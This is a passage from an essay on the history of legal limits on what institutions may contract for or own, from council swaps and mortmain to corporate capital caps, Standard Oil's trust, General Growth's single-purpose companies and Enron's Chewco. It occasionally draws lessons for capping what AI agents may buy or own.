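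In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court held that the state's cities and public utility districts had no power to make these agreements. State law allowed them to buy electricity or own power stations. The court held that a promise to pay for a station that might generate nothing was not a purchase of electricity, and that the agreements gave the cities and districts too little control to count as owners. Without their payments, the agency defaulted on the bonds that summer, then the largest municipal default in American history.

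The banks in the English cases could at least recover what they had paid the councils. The Washington utilities had received neither the bondholders' money nor any electricity, and the agency had spent the money on two unfinished power stations. Bondholders sued the agency, its advisers and others for securities fraud and eventually recovered about $750 million, a small part of what they were owed.

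### Certificates of capacity

The *Hazell* decision also threatened councils' other contracts. In May 1996 Credit Suisse lost two cases in the Court of Appeal over loans that councils had guaranteed. Allerdale had guaranteed a loan to a company it had set up to build a swimming pool, and Waltham Forest had guaranteed one to a company that housed homeless people. The court held that both guarantees were void. The Law Gazette reported that bankers, brokers and councils were predicting the end of the private finance initiative, under which private firms built and ran public facilities on long contracts.

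Parliament responded with the Local Government (Contracts) Act 1997, which lets a council certify that it has the power to make a contract. The certificate must identify the contract's purpose and the statute that gives the council the power. The contract then takes effect as if the council had that power, even if it did not, so the other party no longer bears the risk that both sides have misread the law.

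The limit still applies, because an auditor or someone seeking judicial review can challenge the contract. A court that finds the contract unlawful may still let it stand, taking account of the council's finances and the services it provides. If the court sets the contract aside, local taxpayers fund the contractor's compensation, which is whatever the parties agreed in advance or, if they agreed nothing, damages as if the council had broken a valid contract. The scheme covers only service contracts of at least five years and certain related financing agreements, so it would not have protected an ordinary swap.

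### Did the banks police the limit?

The best argument for making contracts void when a party lacks legal capacity is that it gives the other side a strong reason to check. That incentive should have been most effective with the councils' swaps, because banks have lawyers and money at stake, and they can refuse to sign.

Before 1989 it mostly failed. According to the Bank of England, nobody expressed doubts about councils' powers until 1987, although councils had been using swaps for about five years and the banks' own legal advisers were involved. Some banks had asked for and received assurances from councils that they had the power to make swaps. These assurances gave little protection, because a council cannot give itself a power by promising that it has one. Euromoney's *When even judges don't understand the law* suggests that banks did not press harder because councils seemed "the perfect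 credit risk", since in theory they could not go bust, and because it would have taken a brave lawyer to object.

A careful bank that consulted the most senior lawyers it could find would probably still have been told, wrongly, that councils could use swaps for hedging. Of the two barristers the Audit Commission consulted, the junior one thought all swaps were unlawful and the senior one thought hedging was allowed. Anthony Scrivener, the leading barrister who advised Hammersmith, also thought hedging was allowed.

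Any one bank would also have struggled to see how much Hammersmith was trading with the others. Councils did not have to tell the government before they made a swap, a minister explained in March 1989 (Hansard). The banker at Goldman Sachs eventually noticed the scale of the problem, but by then Hammersmith had been trading heavily for more than a year.

After *Hazell*, banks became very cautious. *Interest rate swaps*, by the solicitors Waller and Dorling, explains that finance lawyers now insist on an express power to make swaps and are reluctant to rely on general wording. They ask for it even from companies, whose contracts the *Companies Act 2006* already protects. The Localism Act 2011 gave English councils the same general powers as an individual, which arguably include making swaps, but banks remained wary. When Plymouth City Council made a swap with Santander to protect itself against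 rising interest rates, *Whiteman criticises 'reckless' council*, by Peters, described it as the first move into the market since the scandal. The head of the public finance accountants' institute said that Plymouth had acted outside its powers.

The threat of a void contract therefore made banks check councils' legal powers, but it also shut careful councils out of a useful market for decades. And the banks learned to check only for wording that permitted the type of contract. A clause allowing Hammersmith to make swaps would have satisfied most of their lawyers, even though it would not have limited the amount.

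Even a bank that takes legal advice can lose money on a void contract. Depfa, an Irish bank, asked Norwegian lawyers whether two municipalities, Haugesund and Narvik, could enter into swaps that were in substance loans. The lawyers wrongly said yes. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London held that the contracts were void but that the municipalities had to return the money, although they had lost much of it on investments. Depfa could not enforce that claim in Norway and sued its lawyers. One of the appeal judges, quoted in Local Government Lawyer, rejected the claim for the unpaid money because the credit risk "was for Depfa – not its legal advisers".

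### The Italian swaps

Much of this litigation now involves foreign public bodies. Braithwaite's *Thirty years of ultra vires* (2018) calls these disputes a "second wave" and finds a contradiction in English law between the courts' sympathy for financial markets and the harshness of the traditional doctrine. Many of the cases concern Italian municipalities that made swaps governed by English law. English courts apply English law to the contract but use Italian law to decide whether the municipality had the capacity to make it.

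In 2020 Italy's Supreme Court held in the *Cattolica* case that municipalities could use derivatives such as swaps to hedge but not to speculate. Two years later the High Court in London relied on that decision to rule that Venice had lacked the capacity to make its swaps. The Court of Appeal reversed this in 2023, finding that the judge had read *Cattolica* too broadly. English judges have also taken a narrower view of speculation than Lord Templeman did. *Derivative contracts*, a page on the local government blog of the barristers' chambers 11KBW, cites a 2021 case holding that a swap is not speculative merely because its outcome is uncertain.

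Turin's dispute with the bank Dexia shows why public bodies keep raising the argument. In 2006 Turin made swaps that fixed the interest on some of its bonds, from 2010, at 5.51% or 6.5% until 2030. Market rates then fell sharply and stayed below 2% from early 2009 until late 2022. In June 2024, after paying for 18 years, Turin sued in Italy to recover what the swaps had cost it. In *Dexia v Torino* (2026), Mr Justice Andrew Baker of the High Court compared the city to a homeowner who fixes a mortgage rate and later sees that a variable rate would have been cheaper. Turin had put the deal out to tender, taken independent advice and listed the payments in its budgets every year. The judge also noted that two Italian Supreme Court decisions of February 2026 had limited the effect of *Cattolica*. The longer a contract lasts, the more likely one side is to regret it, and a limit on capacity gives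 that side a reason to look for a defect.

The certificate is the feature most worth copying for AI agents. A seller could ask for confirmation that a purchase is within the agent's limit and rely on the answer even if it later proves wrong. A bank or registry that sees the agent's other commitments would have to give the confirmation, since councils' assurances about their own powers were worthless. Restitution is a poorer model because an agent may spend everything it receives on computing power and have nothing left to return.

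## Legal limits on how much corporations could own

The English councils had no power to make a swap of any size, but other laws have limited amounts instead. Medieval English kings restricted how much land the Church could acquire, and in the nineteenth century many American states capped the capital of business corporations. These are the closest precedents for a cap on what an AI agent may own. Most of these limits failed, usually because owners put property in somebody else's name or incorporated in another state.

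### Land in a dead hand

Under feudal law, a lord collected a payment when a tenant's heir inherited, took the profits of the land while the heir was a child, and got the land back if there was no heir. A monastery never died, so a lord whose tenant gave land to one lost this income for good. Lawyers called such ownership mortmain, French for "dead hand". An encyclopedia entry, *Mortmain, statute of*, explains that some people gave land to a religious house and received it back free of their military and other obligations.

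Edward I responded in 1279 by forbidding religious bodies to acquire more land. The introduction to the Internet History Sourcebooks Project's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279* describes the aim as keeping land within the state's system of control and taxation. Land acquired in breach of the statute was forfeited. The immediate lord had a year to claim it, after which the right passed to the next lord up and eventually to the king, so the people who lost income from a breach had the right to enforce the rule and a good reason to do so. The statute set no maximum on how much land a religious body could hold. A monastery kept what it already had and could acquire more by buying a licence from the Crown.

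Donors soon found that they could give land to individuals who held it "to the use of" a monastery. The individuals were the legal owners, and the monastery collected the rents. Clergymen ran the courts of equity at the time, and these courts held the nominal owners bound in conscience to hand over the income, according to the Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Mortmain* (1815). A statute of 1391, reprinted in the Ames Foundation's *Uses, the Statute, and the Duke of Norfolk*, extended the ban to land held for the Church's use, whoever the legal owner was. The Church had to get a licence for land already held in this way or see it sold.

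Later charters capped the licence at a stated amount. Harvard's charter of 1650 let the college hold land worth up to £500 a year, and any amount of money. New York's charter for Cornell University capped land and other property together at $3 million. When Jennie McGraw Fiske, a lumber heiress, died in 1881 and left Cornell much of her estate, her husband and relatives argued that the university had already reached its limit. Much of the dispute was about whether Cornell's profits from western timber land counted. The state legislature removed the limit in 1882, too late for this gift. In *Cornell University v. Fiske* (1890), the US Supreme Court let the family keep the money. Few limits on property have worked as well, and this one worked because someone else stood to receive whatever Cornell could not.

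### American ceilings on capital

American legislators worried about business corporations for some of the same reasons that English kings had worried about monasteries. The *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (1933), from a Supreme Court case about a Florida tax on chain stores, lists the fear that perpetual corporations would absorb capital and cause evils like those of mortmain. Many early laws therefore limited a corporation's size and restricted its life to 20, 30 or 50 years.

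New York's law of 1811 let manufacturers incorporate by filing a certificate instead of asking the legislature for a charter. It limited each company's capital stock, meaning the face value of the shares it could issue, to $100,000. Other states followed, and legislatures repeatedly raised their limits before abolishing them. The table shows some of the general limits that Brandeis recorded.

| State | Earlier limits | Last limit | Removed |
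|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $100,000 (1811); $2 million (1875) | $5 million (1881) | 1890 |
| Massachusetts | $200,000 (1851); $500,000 (1855) | $1 million (1871) | 1899 |
| Maine | $50,000 (1862); $500,000 (1876) | $10 million (1891) | 1901 |
| New Hampshire | $1 million (until 1907) | $5 million (1907) | 1919 |
| Michigan | $100,000 at first; up to $25 million (1903) | $50 million (1917) | 1921 |

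Many limits varied by industry, apparently according to how large legislators thought an efficient firm needed to be. The footnotes to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933) record that Massachusetts limited companies that carried goods to $1 million and those that bred herring to $5,000. New York limited ocean shipping companies to $2 million in 1852, raised the limit in steps to $20 million by 1867, and cut it to $4 million in 1875.

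Brandeis overstated how common these limits were when he called them "long universal". *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access* (Hilt, 2017) reports that 27 states and territories had general incorporation laws for manufacturers in 1860. Only 41% of them set a maximum capital, and 37% set a minimum. None of the mid-Atlantic states set a maximum, including New York. New York had evidently dropped its 1811 maximum for manufacturers by then, and it imposed a new one on general business corporations in 1875.

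The 1811 ceiling does not seem to have troubled many firms at first. In *Manufacturing companies chartered in New York*, Lamoreaux counts 80 manufacturers that incorporated under the general law from 1812 to 1814 and 13 that got special charters. A company that wanted to be larger could still ask the legislature for a special charter, so the ceiling marked the size above which it needed political approval. This was a drawback, because bribery and favouritism over special charters were a large part of the reason for having general laws.

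Capping a company's capital stock is also a poor way to limit what it owns. A company that raised $100,000 from shareholders and borrowed another $100,000 could buy $200,000 worth of mills, and it could add to them out of profits without issuing new shares. States tried to solve part of this problem by limiting debt, and almost half still did so in 1903. Maryland limited holdings more directly by barring mining companies in most counties from owning more than 500 acres.

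Most states also barred corporations from owning shares in one another. Without that rule, a company that had reached its limit could have set up a second company and owned more through it. But people could still own shares in as many corporations as they liked.

### One set of trustees

Standard Oil's owners exploited this difference. According to *Industrial combinations and trusts*, they made a trust agreement in 1879 and a fuller one in January 1882, which covered the shares of forty corporations. The shareholders transferred their shares to nine trustees and received certificates entitling them to a portion of the combined profits. The trustees got 34,993 of the 35,000 shares in the Standard Oil Company of Ohio, and the directors kept the other seven.

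The trustees could now choose the directors of every company, including themselves. On paper, each company kept its own charter, property and amount of capital, so a ceiling on each company separately could not have stopped the combination. Others copied the arrangement. The American Cotton Oil Trust brought together some 85 businesses in 1884, and distillers and sugar refiners formed trusts in 1887.

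New York's attorney general challenged the sugar trust by suing to dissolve one of its members, the North River Sugar Refining Company. The company's shareholders had voted unanimously in April 1887 to join the combination and then, in November, to withdraw. Three weeks later they sold all their shares for $325,000 to John Searles, an officer of another refinery in the trust. He exchanged the shares for trust certificates with a face value of $700,000, less a 15% deduction, and the trust's board stopped the refinery from refining sugar.

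In *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co* (1890), the company's lawyers argued that it had done nothing wrong because it had not acted. Its shareholders had disposed of their own shares, and a corporation is a separate person from its shareholders. Judge Finch rejected this argument for New York's highest court. If every shareholder and director acts together to give away a company's independence, the state can treat that as the company's conduct. The directors could also have refused to register the trustees as shareholders.

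Finch then held that corporations could not form a partnership with each other, directly or through a trust. State law allowed manufacturers to merge, but the state would have supervised the merged company and limited its capital to the fair value of the businesses it absorbed. The trust had avoided both conditions and issued certificates for about twice that value. This is as close as the decision came to enforcing a limit on capital.

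A lower court had reached the same result in January 1889. That ruling did the sugar trust very little harm, although a cable in Papers Past's *American Trade Trusts* reported that newspapers agreed it was a death blow to the trusts. The dissolved company had already stopped refining sugar, and Finch had conceded that it would be difficult to see what the company had done wrong if the shareholders had really sold their shares outright.

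Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, brought a similar case against Standard Oil of Ohio. The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, a chapter of Ida Tarbell's history of the company, describes how the politician Marcus Hanna and others pressed him to drop it. Watson won in 1892. In *State v. Standard Oil Co*, Judge Minshall called a corporation's separate existence a fiction, which courts should ignore when people use it to defeat its purpose. The trustees held nearly all the shares and had a duty to run the company for the benefit of the trust's certificate holders, so they controlled its business as fully as if it had formally transferred its property to them. The trust agreement was also void because its purpose was to create a monopoly. The court ordered the company to stop performing the agreement but let it keep its charter because the state had waited too long to demand forfeiture.

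The trust resolved to dissolve on 21 March 1892, according to the court record indexed by Applied Antitrust. Tarbell called this an "apparent dissolution". Certificate holders could exchange their certificates for shares in the separate companies, so the same few men had the largest holdings in all of them.

### New Jersey's better offer

By then there was a safer way to combine companies. In 1888 New Jersey had begun to let corporations buy shares in other corporations, and in 1893 it removed the remaining conditions. A holding company, which exists to own shares in other companies, could do openly what the trustees had done. This arrangement also fitted Finch's concession, because the holding company actually bought the shares. An editor's note published with his decision already mentioned new corporations formed only to hold another's stock. The sugar refiners reorganised as a New Jersey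 corporation in 1891, and in 1899 Standard Oil of New Jersey took control of the companies that had been in the oil trust.

New Jersey also let its corporations do all their business elsewhere, so a New York firm could incorporate in New Jersey without moving its operations. In the first seven months of 1899, 1,336 companies incorporated in New Jersey with a combined authorised capital of over $2 billion. New York's comptroller complained that the state had contributed more capital to these incorporations than any other and had received little tax in return. The seven largest trusts in 1904 were all New Jersey corporations.

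Brandeis argued that the big industrial states gave up their ceilings because they thought it "futile to insist" on limits that a company could escape by getting its charter elsewhere, not because they had changed their minds about large corporations. He was a lifelong opponent of big business and had a motive to tell the story this way, but New York's own records support him. The state abolished its ceiling in 1890, after companies had begun to leave for New Jersey. Two years later the governor approved a special charter for General Electric and explained that the company would otherwise incorporate in New Jersey. Massachusetts gave a similar reason for revising its law in 1903.

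This also helps explain why ceilings had lasted so long. Hilt notes that before the Civil War, a corporation could not easily operate in a state that had not chartered it. Its owners could get a charter from a state with a higher ceiling, but they usually had to move the business there.

New Jersey then lost corporations in the same way. In February 1913 Governor Woodrow Wilson, the president-elect, signed seven antitrust laws, the Seven Sisters, which among other things barred most new holding companies. Corporations turned to Delaware, which had copied New Jersey's permissive law in 1899. New Jersey repealed most of the seven acts in 1917 and the rest in 1920, but never regained its lead.

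The Sherman Act, a federal antitrust statute, was harder to escape because it applied wherever a company had its charter. The US Supreme Court used it in 1911 to break up Standard Oil of New Jersey. The Act prohibits monopolising and restraining trade, but it sets no maximum on what a company may own.

### Fifty thousand dollars of land in Utah

Congress limited how much land some corporations could own in the territories, which it governed directly because they were not yet states. An 1862 act against polygamy, aimed at the Mormon Church in Utah, barred religious and charitable corporations in the territories from holding more than $50,000 of real estate. They had to forfeit anything above that to the United States, although the act protected land they already held.

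For about 25 years the government hardly enforced the limit. Brigham Young, the Church's president, held a good deal of its property in his own name, which made it hard to say how much the Church owned. When Young died in 1877, his executors and the Church's leaders had to separate his property from the Church's, and some of his heirs sued. An owner who gets around a ceiling by using a nominee, someone who holds property in name for somebody else, has to accept the risk of a dispute over who owns it.

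In 1887 Congress dissolved the Church's corporation and told the attorney general to recover property held in breach of the 1862 act. The Church had been moving assets to individuals and local congregations, and a court-appointed receiver tried to recover those too. In *Late Corporation v. United States* (1890) the Supreme Court upheld the dissolution and the seizure by six votes to three. The majority held that Congress could revoke a territorial charter, that a dissolved charity's property did not go back to its members or donors, and that the government could direct the property to other charitable uses.

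So nominees did not protect the property once the government was determined to find it. But the government was using the land limit to pressure the Church into ending polygamy. Church leaders publicly gave up polygamy later that year, and by 1896 Congress had returned what was left of the property. A limit that officials ignore for decades and then enforce against an unpopular owner is a poor model for AI agents, even if it eventually works.

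### Counting by control

Each of these evasions relied on a law that counted owners one at a time. The later remedy was an aggregation rule.

The Florida tax that Brandeis defended had a simple version. It was a graduated licence fee, so it made growth expensive without setting a ceiling. The fee depended on the number of stores "under the same general management, supervision or ownership", which meant that an owner could not reduce it by putting each store in a separate company. For an owner with 100 stores in more than one county, the annual fees were as follows:

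| Stores | Fee for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | $5 | $5 |
| 2nd to 15th | $15 | $210 |
| 16th to 30th | $20 | $300 |
| 31st to 50th | $30 | $600 |
| 51st to 75th | $40 | $1,000 |
| 76th to 100th | $50 | $1,250 |
| All 100 | | $3,365 |

A hundred independent shopkeepers would have paid $500 in total, even if they had joined a "voluntary chain" to buy their stock together. The chain stores complained that such groups got nearly all the advantages of a chain without paying a chain's tax. Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, answered that one owner with many stores is different from many owners who cooperate. The Court upheld the principle of charging by the number of stores but struck down the higher rates for chains that crossed a county line.

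Florida's tax was on operating stores in the state, so a corporation could not avoid it by holding a Delaware charter. Brandeis thought a state could go further and bar large corporations from doing local business. States that wanted to keep their limits on how much corporations could own might therefore have applied them to every corporation doing business within their borders, though they could not have used this power to shut out interstate trade.

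American bank regulation sets a true ceiling on lending to one borrower and has a rule for adding related loans together. A national bank may generally lend one borrower no more than 15% of the bank's capital and surplus, with a further 10% for loans secured by assets that are easy to sell. Suppose a bank has $200 million of capital and surplus, which makes the basic limit $30 million. One woman owns a building firm, a timber supplier and a haulage firm, and each applies for an unsecured loan of $12 million. Each loan is well below the limit, but the three total $36 million, which would exceed it if they were counted together.

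Under the federal combination rules, the bank must add loans together if one borrower's loan is for the direct benefit of another, or if the borrowers form a "common enterprise". Borrowers can form a common enterprise if they are under common control and depend on each other financially, for example because one gets at least half of its receipts from the other. If the timber supplier and the haulage firm each earn 60% of their revenue from the building firm, the bank must count all three loans as one and lend $6 million less. If the haulage firm earns only 20% of its revenue from the building firm and can repay its loan from other customers' payments, the bank can normally count that loan separately. The other two loans come to $24 million, and the bank can make all three.

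Common ownership alone therefore does not trigger the 15% limit, but a separate 50% limit applies to an owner and the companies in which that owner has a majority of the votes. The rules are meant to stop a single failure from bankrupting the bank, so they are looser than a cap on economic power would need to be. Three profitable firms with different customers are unlikely to default together, even if the same person owns them.

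The bank has to apply the limit before it lends, and it can demand accounts and ownership records from the borrower. If it lends too much, the borrower still has to repay, as the Supreme Court held in *Gold-Mining Company v. National Bank* (1877), and directors who knowingly approved the loan can be personally liable for the bank's losses. This avoids the main defect of the English swaps cases, where a breach of the limit let one side escape its bargain. But each bank counts only its own loans, so the rule limits the bank's exposure without capping the borrower's total debt. The owner in the example could borrow another $36 million from a second bank.

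A cap on AI agents should copy the corporate limits that counted holdings by who controlled them. A bank or a seller of computing power could add together the accounts of all agents that have the same operator or depend on the same source of money, so an operator would gain nothing by dividing its business among a hundred companies. But banks and sellers would have to share their figures to cap an operator's total across all of them. Operators could also move to a country without the limit, as American companies once moved to New Jersey, unless the limit applied wherever their agents did business.

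## Single-purpose companies and the General Growth bankruptcy

Lenders also require limits on what the companies that borrow from them can do. A single-purpose company is set up to hold one asset or do one thing, and its documents restrict its other activities and debts. American owners of malls, offices and apartment buildings commonly use these companies to take out large mortgages. The companies usually keep to their limits, unlike many of the companies in the earlier sections. In 2009 General Growth, one of the largest American mall owners, put hundreds of its subsidiaries into bankruptcy at once, which showed how far the limits protected lenders.

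### One mall, one mortgage

Suppose a developer owns ten malls and wants to borrow $70 million against one worth $100 million. If the developer borrows in its own name and a failed project in another state bankrupts it, bankruptcy law will stop the lender from foreclosing, even if this mall is doing well. The lender therefore asks the developer to transfer the mall to a new company, which takes out the loan.

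The new company's purpose clause allows it only to own and run this mall. Its only permitted debts are the mortgage and ordinary bills for things like cleaning and repairs. This is a true cap on debt, close to the borrowing limit that Keith Stainton thought would protect creditors better than an objects clause. Because the company has no other large creditors, the lender has little competition for its money. The documents also restrict mergers, sales of the mall and changes to the documents themselves.

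Separateness covenants are promises to keep the company's accounts, assets and decisions apart from the developer's. For example, the mall company signs leases in its own name and does not pay the other malls' bills. Their main purpose is to prevent substantive consolidation, in which a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies.

The lender may also require one or two independent directors (called managers in a limited liability company, or LLC), who have no other ties to the developer. The company cannot file for bankruptcy unless they agree. Lenders use this indirect method because American courts generally refuse to enforce a borrower's promise never to file, as Jones Day's *Chapter 11 Filing Without Consent of Independent Director Dismissed as Unauthorized* (2025) explains.

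Sometimes a second lender makes a loan to another single-purpose company, which exists only to own the first company. The sugar refiners used a holding company to escape limits on size, but here the lender restricts the holding company too.

### Why General Growth filed

General Growth Properties owned or managed more than 200 shopping centres in 44 states and had about 750 subsidiaries and affiliates. Its property companies owed about $18.3 billion on mortgages, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re General Growth Properties, Inc* (2009). Investors held many of these loans through commercial mortgage-backed securities, bonds paid from a pool of mortgages. Ropes & Gray's *Bankruptcy Court Maintains the Status Quo Allaying Fears of CMBS Industry* (2009) reports that General Growth was thought to be the largest borrower in that market, with $15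 billion of about $800 billion outstanding.

The malls were doing well, and the group's operating income from its properties rose 4.5% in 2008. But most of the loans ran for three to seven years, with a large payment due at the end that General Growth had always planned to make by borrowing again. In the last quarter of 2008, new issues of mortgage securities fell 98% from a year earlier. The firms that administered the loans would not discuss new terms until a loan was in default or close to it. When General Growth tried to arrange a meeting with the firms that had the power to renegotiate, only one was willing to come.

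On 16 April 2009, 360 companies in the General Growth group filed under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. Another 28 followed six days later. The 388 included single-purpose companies that owned about 160 of the group's mall properties, according to a note by Ropes & Gray (2009).

### The replaced managers

Many of these companies needed the consent of independent managers to file for bankruptcy. Corporation Service Company had supplied at least two managers, who sat on the boards of more than 150 of the companies and apparently had no expertise in real estate. General Growth dismissed them from many of these boards without telling them and appointed two people with more business experience. The dismissal letter covered 159 companies, was dated the day of the first filings and gave 4 March as the effective date. General Growth's president testified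 that the group wanted managers who understood restructuring, and had kept the change quiet to avoid publicity about its plans.

MetLife and two firms acting for other lenders asked the court to dismiss about twenty of the cases. They argued that the filings were premature, because none of these mortgages was due before March 2010, and that General Growth had acted in bad faith. Judge Allan Gropper refused in August 2009.

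He pointed out that a company does not have to be insolvent to file for bankruptcy. Nobody knew when the mortgage market would recover, so the mall companies had no obvious way to repay loans due over the next few years. The law did not require them to wait for a default.

The lenders also argued that the court should look at each mall company alone, since that was the point of a single-purpose company. Gropper answered that the lenders had knowingly lent to members of a large group, on terms that required each borrower to refinance or get help from its parent. If the group could no longer borrow, each mall company was in trouble too, and its managers could take that into account.

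The documents required the independent managers to consider only the interests of the company and its creditors, "to the extent permitted by law". They also gave the managers the same duties as directors of a Delaware corporation. Delaware's Supreme Court had held in 2007 that the directors of a solvent corporation must act for the benefit of its shareholders. The lenders had insisted that the mall companies were solvent, so by their own argument the managers had to consider General Growth's interests. Gropper wrote that lenders were "mistaken" if they thought an independent manager could serve solely to vote against bankruptcy on their behalf.

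The judge called the dismissals "admittedly surreptitious" but found that the documents allowed them. They may not have changed the result, because the two original managers voted for bankruptcy at the companies where they still served. Even so, the lenders had left the owner free to replace the managers who were supposed to restrain it.

### What the lenders lost and kept

The rating agency DBRS warned that a ruling in the case could have a "devastating impact" on the market for mortgage securities, according to HousingWire's *DBRS Considers Impact GGP Bankruptcy Structured Finance*. Substantive consolidation was a serious danger for lenders because it would have undone the separation they had bargained for. It did not happen, and Gropper stated that nothing in his decision supported it. In May he had let the mall companies pass surplus cash up to the parent, but the lenders kept receiving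 ordinary interest and got a claim on the transferred cash.

In December 2009 he approved new terms for $11.6 billion of the loans (The Honolulu Advertiser, *General Growth wins court approval to restructure loans totalling $11.6B*, 2009). General Growth agreed to repay them in full. The interest rate stayed the same on all but one of the first 87 loans, and the plan for those loans would cost General Growth more than $400 million (FashionNetwork, *Judge OKs General Growth plan with property lenders*). The lenders also received overdue principal, larger reserves and a fee of at least 1% (Gibson Dunn, 2010). In return they gave up late fees and the higher interest they could have charged after a default.

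They also had to wait, since no loan would now fall due before January 2014. National Mortgage News' *GGP Gets Bankruptcys Courts OK on Reorganization Plans* reports that the first group of loans would run for an average of 6.4 years from January 2010. If the $70 million loan in the earlier example had been due in 2010, its lender would have received a fee of at least $700,000 and full repayment, but possibly not until 2016.

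Lawyers disagreed about what this meant for single-purpose companies. The law firm Kaye Scholer argues in *General Growth Properties Project-Level Lenders Fare Well in GGP Bankruptcy Plan* (2009) that the settlement "speaks well to the integrity" of the structure. Gibson Dunn replies that bankruptcy had forced the lenders to renegotiate even though most of the properties were performing. The separateness covenants had preserved each lender's claim on its own mall, but the requirement for independent managers had not kept the malls out of bankruptcy.

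### Tighter documents

The new loan terms were meant to fix that weakness. Each mall company had to have two independent directors. The lender had to receive 15 business days' notice of any replacement and could object unless a recognised firm supplied the person. The directors could consider only the interests of the company and its lender. The companies had to become Delaware LLCs, because Delaware lets an LLC's documents reduce its managers' duties to its owners.

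The strongest new term was probably a guarantee from the parent, which would owe the whole debt if the mall company filed for bankruptcy again. Under an ordinary mortgage of this kind, the lender can take the mall but cannot pursue the parent for any shortfall. Cox Castle's *SPE Provisions After GGP* explains that owners seldom file when they have given such guarantees, but Goodwin's *GGP Ruling Exposes Weaknesses in Popular Bankruptcy Remote SPE Structures* (2009) gives Extended Stay Hotels as an exception.

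Lenders kept lending to single-purpose companies after the General Growth bankruptcy. In one pool of mortgages that Standard & Poor's examined, apparently in 2011, all but one of the borrowers were single-purpose companies. Borrowers with at least one independent director and a lawyer's opinion against consolidation accounted for 85.5% of the pool by value.

Courts still disagree about how far a lender can go to stop a borrower from filing for bankruptcy. In 2016 a Delaware bankruptcy court struck down a clause that let a creditor block a filing by holding a single share, because the creditor owed no duty to anyone but itself. Two years later a federal appeals court upheld a veto for a shareholder that one of the company's creditors controlled. The lender's safest option seems to be giving the veto to a director who owes duties to the company, although that director may decide that the company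 should file.

An independent manager may do little in practice, as the bankruptcy of a Chicago apartment building's owner shows. The owner, a single-purpose company, borrowed $26 million in 2020 and did not repay the loan when it fell due in October 2023. In February 2024, the day before a hearing in the foreclosure case, the company filed for bankruptcy without asking its independent manager, who served more than 500 companies. The man who signed the petition later testified that he did not recognise her name, although he had signed his own name in her signature block in the company's founding agreement. The company had not paid her firm since August 2022, and she learned of the bankruptcy from a subpoena two months after the filing.

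In *In re 301 W North Avenue, LLC* (2025), Judge David Cleary of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the company's bankruptcy case because its independent manager had never consented to the filing. Her missing consent mattered because the lender had a good reason to raise it in court, since the company had proposed to settle the lender's $30.4 million claim by paying either $17.8 million or monthly instalments over 30 years. The company has appealed.

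Lenders are making the same argument in the First Brands bankruptcy. Covington's *Bankruptcy Remote Structures Tested in First Brands Group Cases* (2026) reports that lenders to three of the group's inventory-financing companies asked the court to dismiss those companies' cases because a "qualified independent manager" had not agreed to the filings.

### Enron's separate companies

Mall lenders want the borrower to be separate from its parent, whereas the energy company Enron needed its special-purpose entities only to look separate, so that it could leave their debts out of its accounts. *Report of Investigation*, by Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), describes what went wrong. All three were Enron directors, though Powers and Troubh joined the board only after the scandal broke.

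Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could leave an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity, had contributed at least 3% of the entity's capital, and kept that money at risk. This minimum did not limit how much the entity could borrow in total.

In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out California's public employees' pension fund, its partner in an investment partnership called JEDI. To keep JEDI's debts out of its accounts, Enron needed a new partner that was independent. It helped Michael Kopper, an employee who reported to Andrew Fastow, later Enron's chief financial officer, to set up Chewco, named after Chewbacca in *Star Wars*. They could not find an outside investor, so they raised the money as follows:

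| Source of Chewco's money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Barclays loan, guaranteed by Enron | $240 million |
| Advance from JEDI | $132 million |
| Barclays "equity loans" to Chewco's limited partner and its owner | $11.4 million |
| Kopper's own investment | $125,000 |
| Total | about $383.5 million |

The last two amounts come to just over 3% of the total. The documents for the "equity loans" called the interest "yield", so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as an investment. Barclays then demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, and the cash came from JEDI. Even if the "equity loans" counted as outside investment, at most $4.9 million, or 1.3% of Chewco's capital, was still at risk.

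In November 2001 Enron admitted that the debts of Chewco and JEDI belonged in its accounts. The correction added $711 million to its reported debt for 1997 and at least $561 million for each of the next three years. It also cut Enron's reported profits for those four years by $405 million, about 15%. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than a month later. By then Kopper and a friend had received more than $10 million from Enron's purchase of Chewco's stake.

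Barclays watched its money carefully, but it had little reason to care whether Chewco was independent, because Enron had guaranteed the main loan. Barclays' demand for cash security broke the 3% rule. The rule mattered to Enron's shareholders and other creditors, who had no part in the negotiations. They relied on the auditor, Arthur Andersen, which billed Enron $80,000 for reviewing the transaction in 1997. Andersen's chief executive later testified that the firm had not known about the cash security.

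### When the public bears the risk

A mall lender can refuse to lend until it is satisfied with the limits, and can often enforce them without going to court. For example, when the owner of General Growth's Tucson mall did not repay a $118 million loan by the expected date in October 2008, the interest rate rose from 5% to 9.26% and the mall's surplus cash went towards the debt.

But the lender is protecting its own money. Suppose the roof of the mall in the first example collapses and injures shoppers, who win $50 million in damages. If the mall is still worth $100 million, the lender takes its $70 million first and the shoppers share the remaining $30 million, plus any insurance. They normally cannot collect from the developer's other nine malls, because the separation that protects the lender also protects the developer from their claims. The lender may have required the company to buy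 insurance, but has no reason to insist on enough to pay every victim.

Bankruptcy courts sometimes protect people who had no chance to negotiate. Gropper's opinion describes a 2005 case in which two companies filed for bankruptcy to avoid a possible judgment in a personal injury suit. The court dismissed the case because the companies were healthy and owed only $14,075. Pillsbury's *Bankruptcy Court Dismisses Case Manufactured Cap Lease Damages* reports a similar dismissal in 2025. National Resilience had created a company called Bedmar to get rid of unwanted leases, and a Delaware court dismissed Bedmar's bankruptcy because its financial distress was "manufactured". These decisions kept companies from misusing bankruptcy, but they did not make anyone responsible for supervising a company before it caused harm.

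An insurer could do that job if the law required the company to carry liability insurance. The insurer would have to pay the victims, so it would have reason to inspect the mall and set conditions, as a lender does. It would still care little about losses above the policy's limit. Neither a lender nor an insurer would have much reason to stop the company from becoming too large or powerful, since a richer borrower is usually a safer one.

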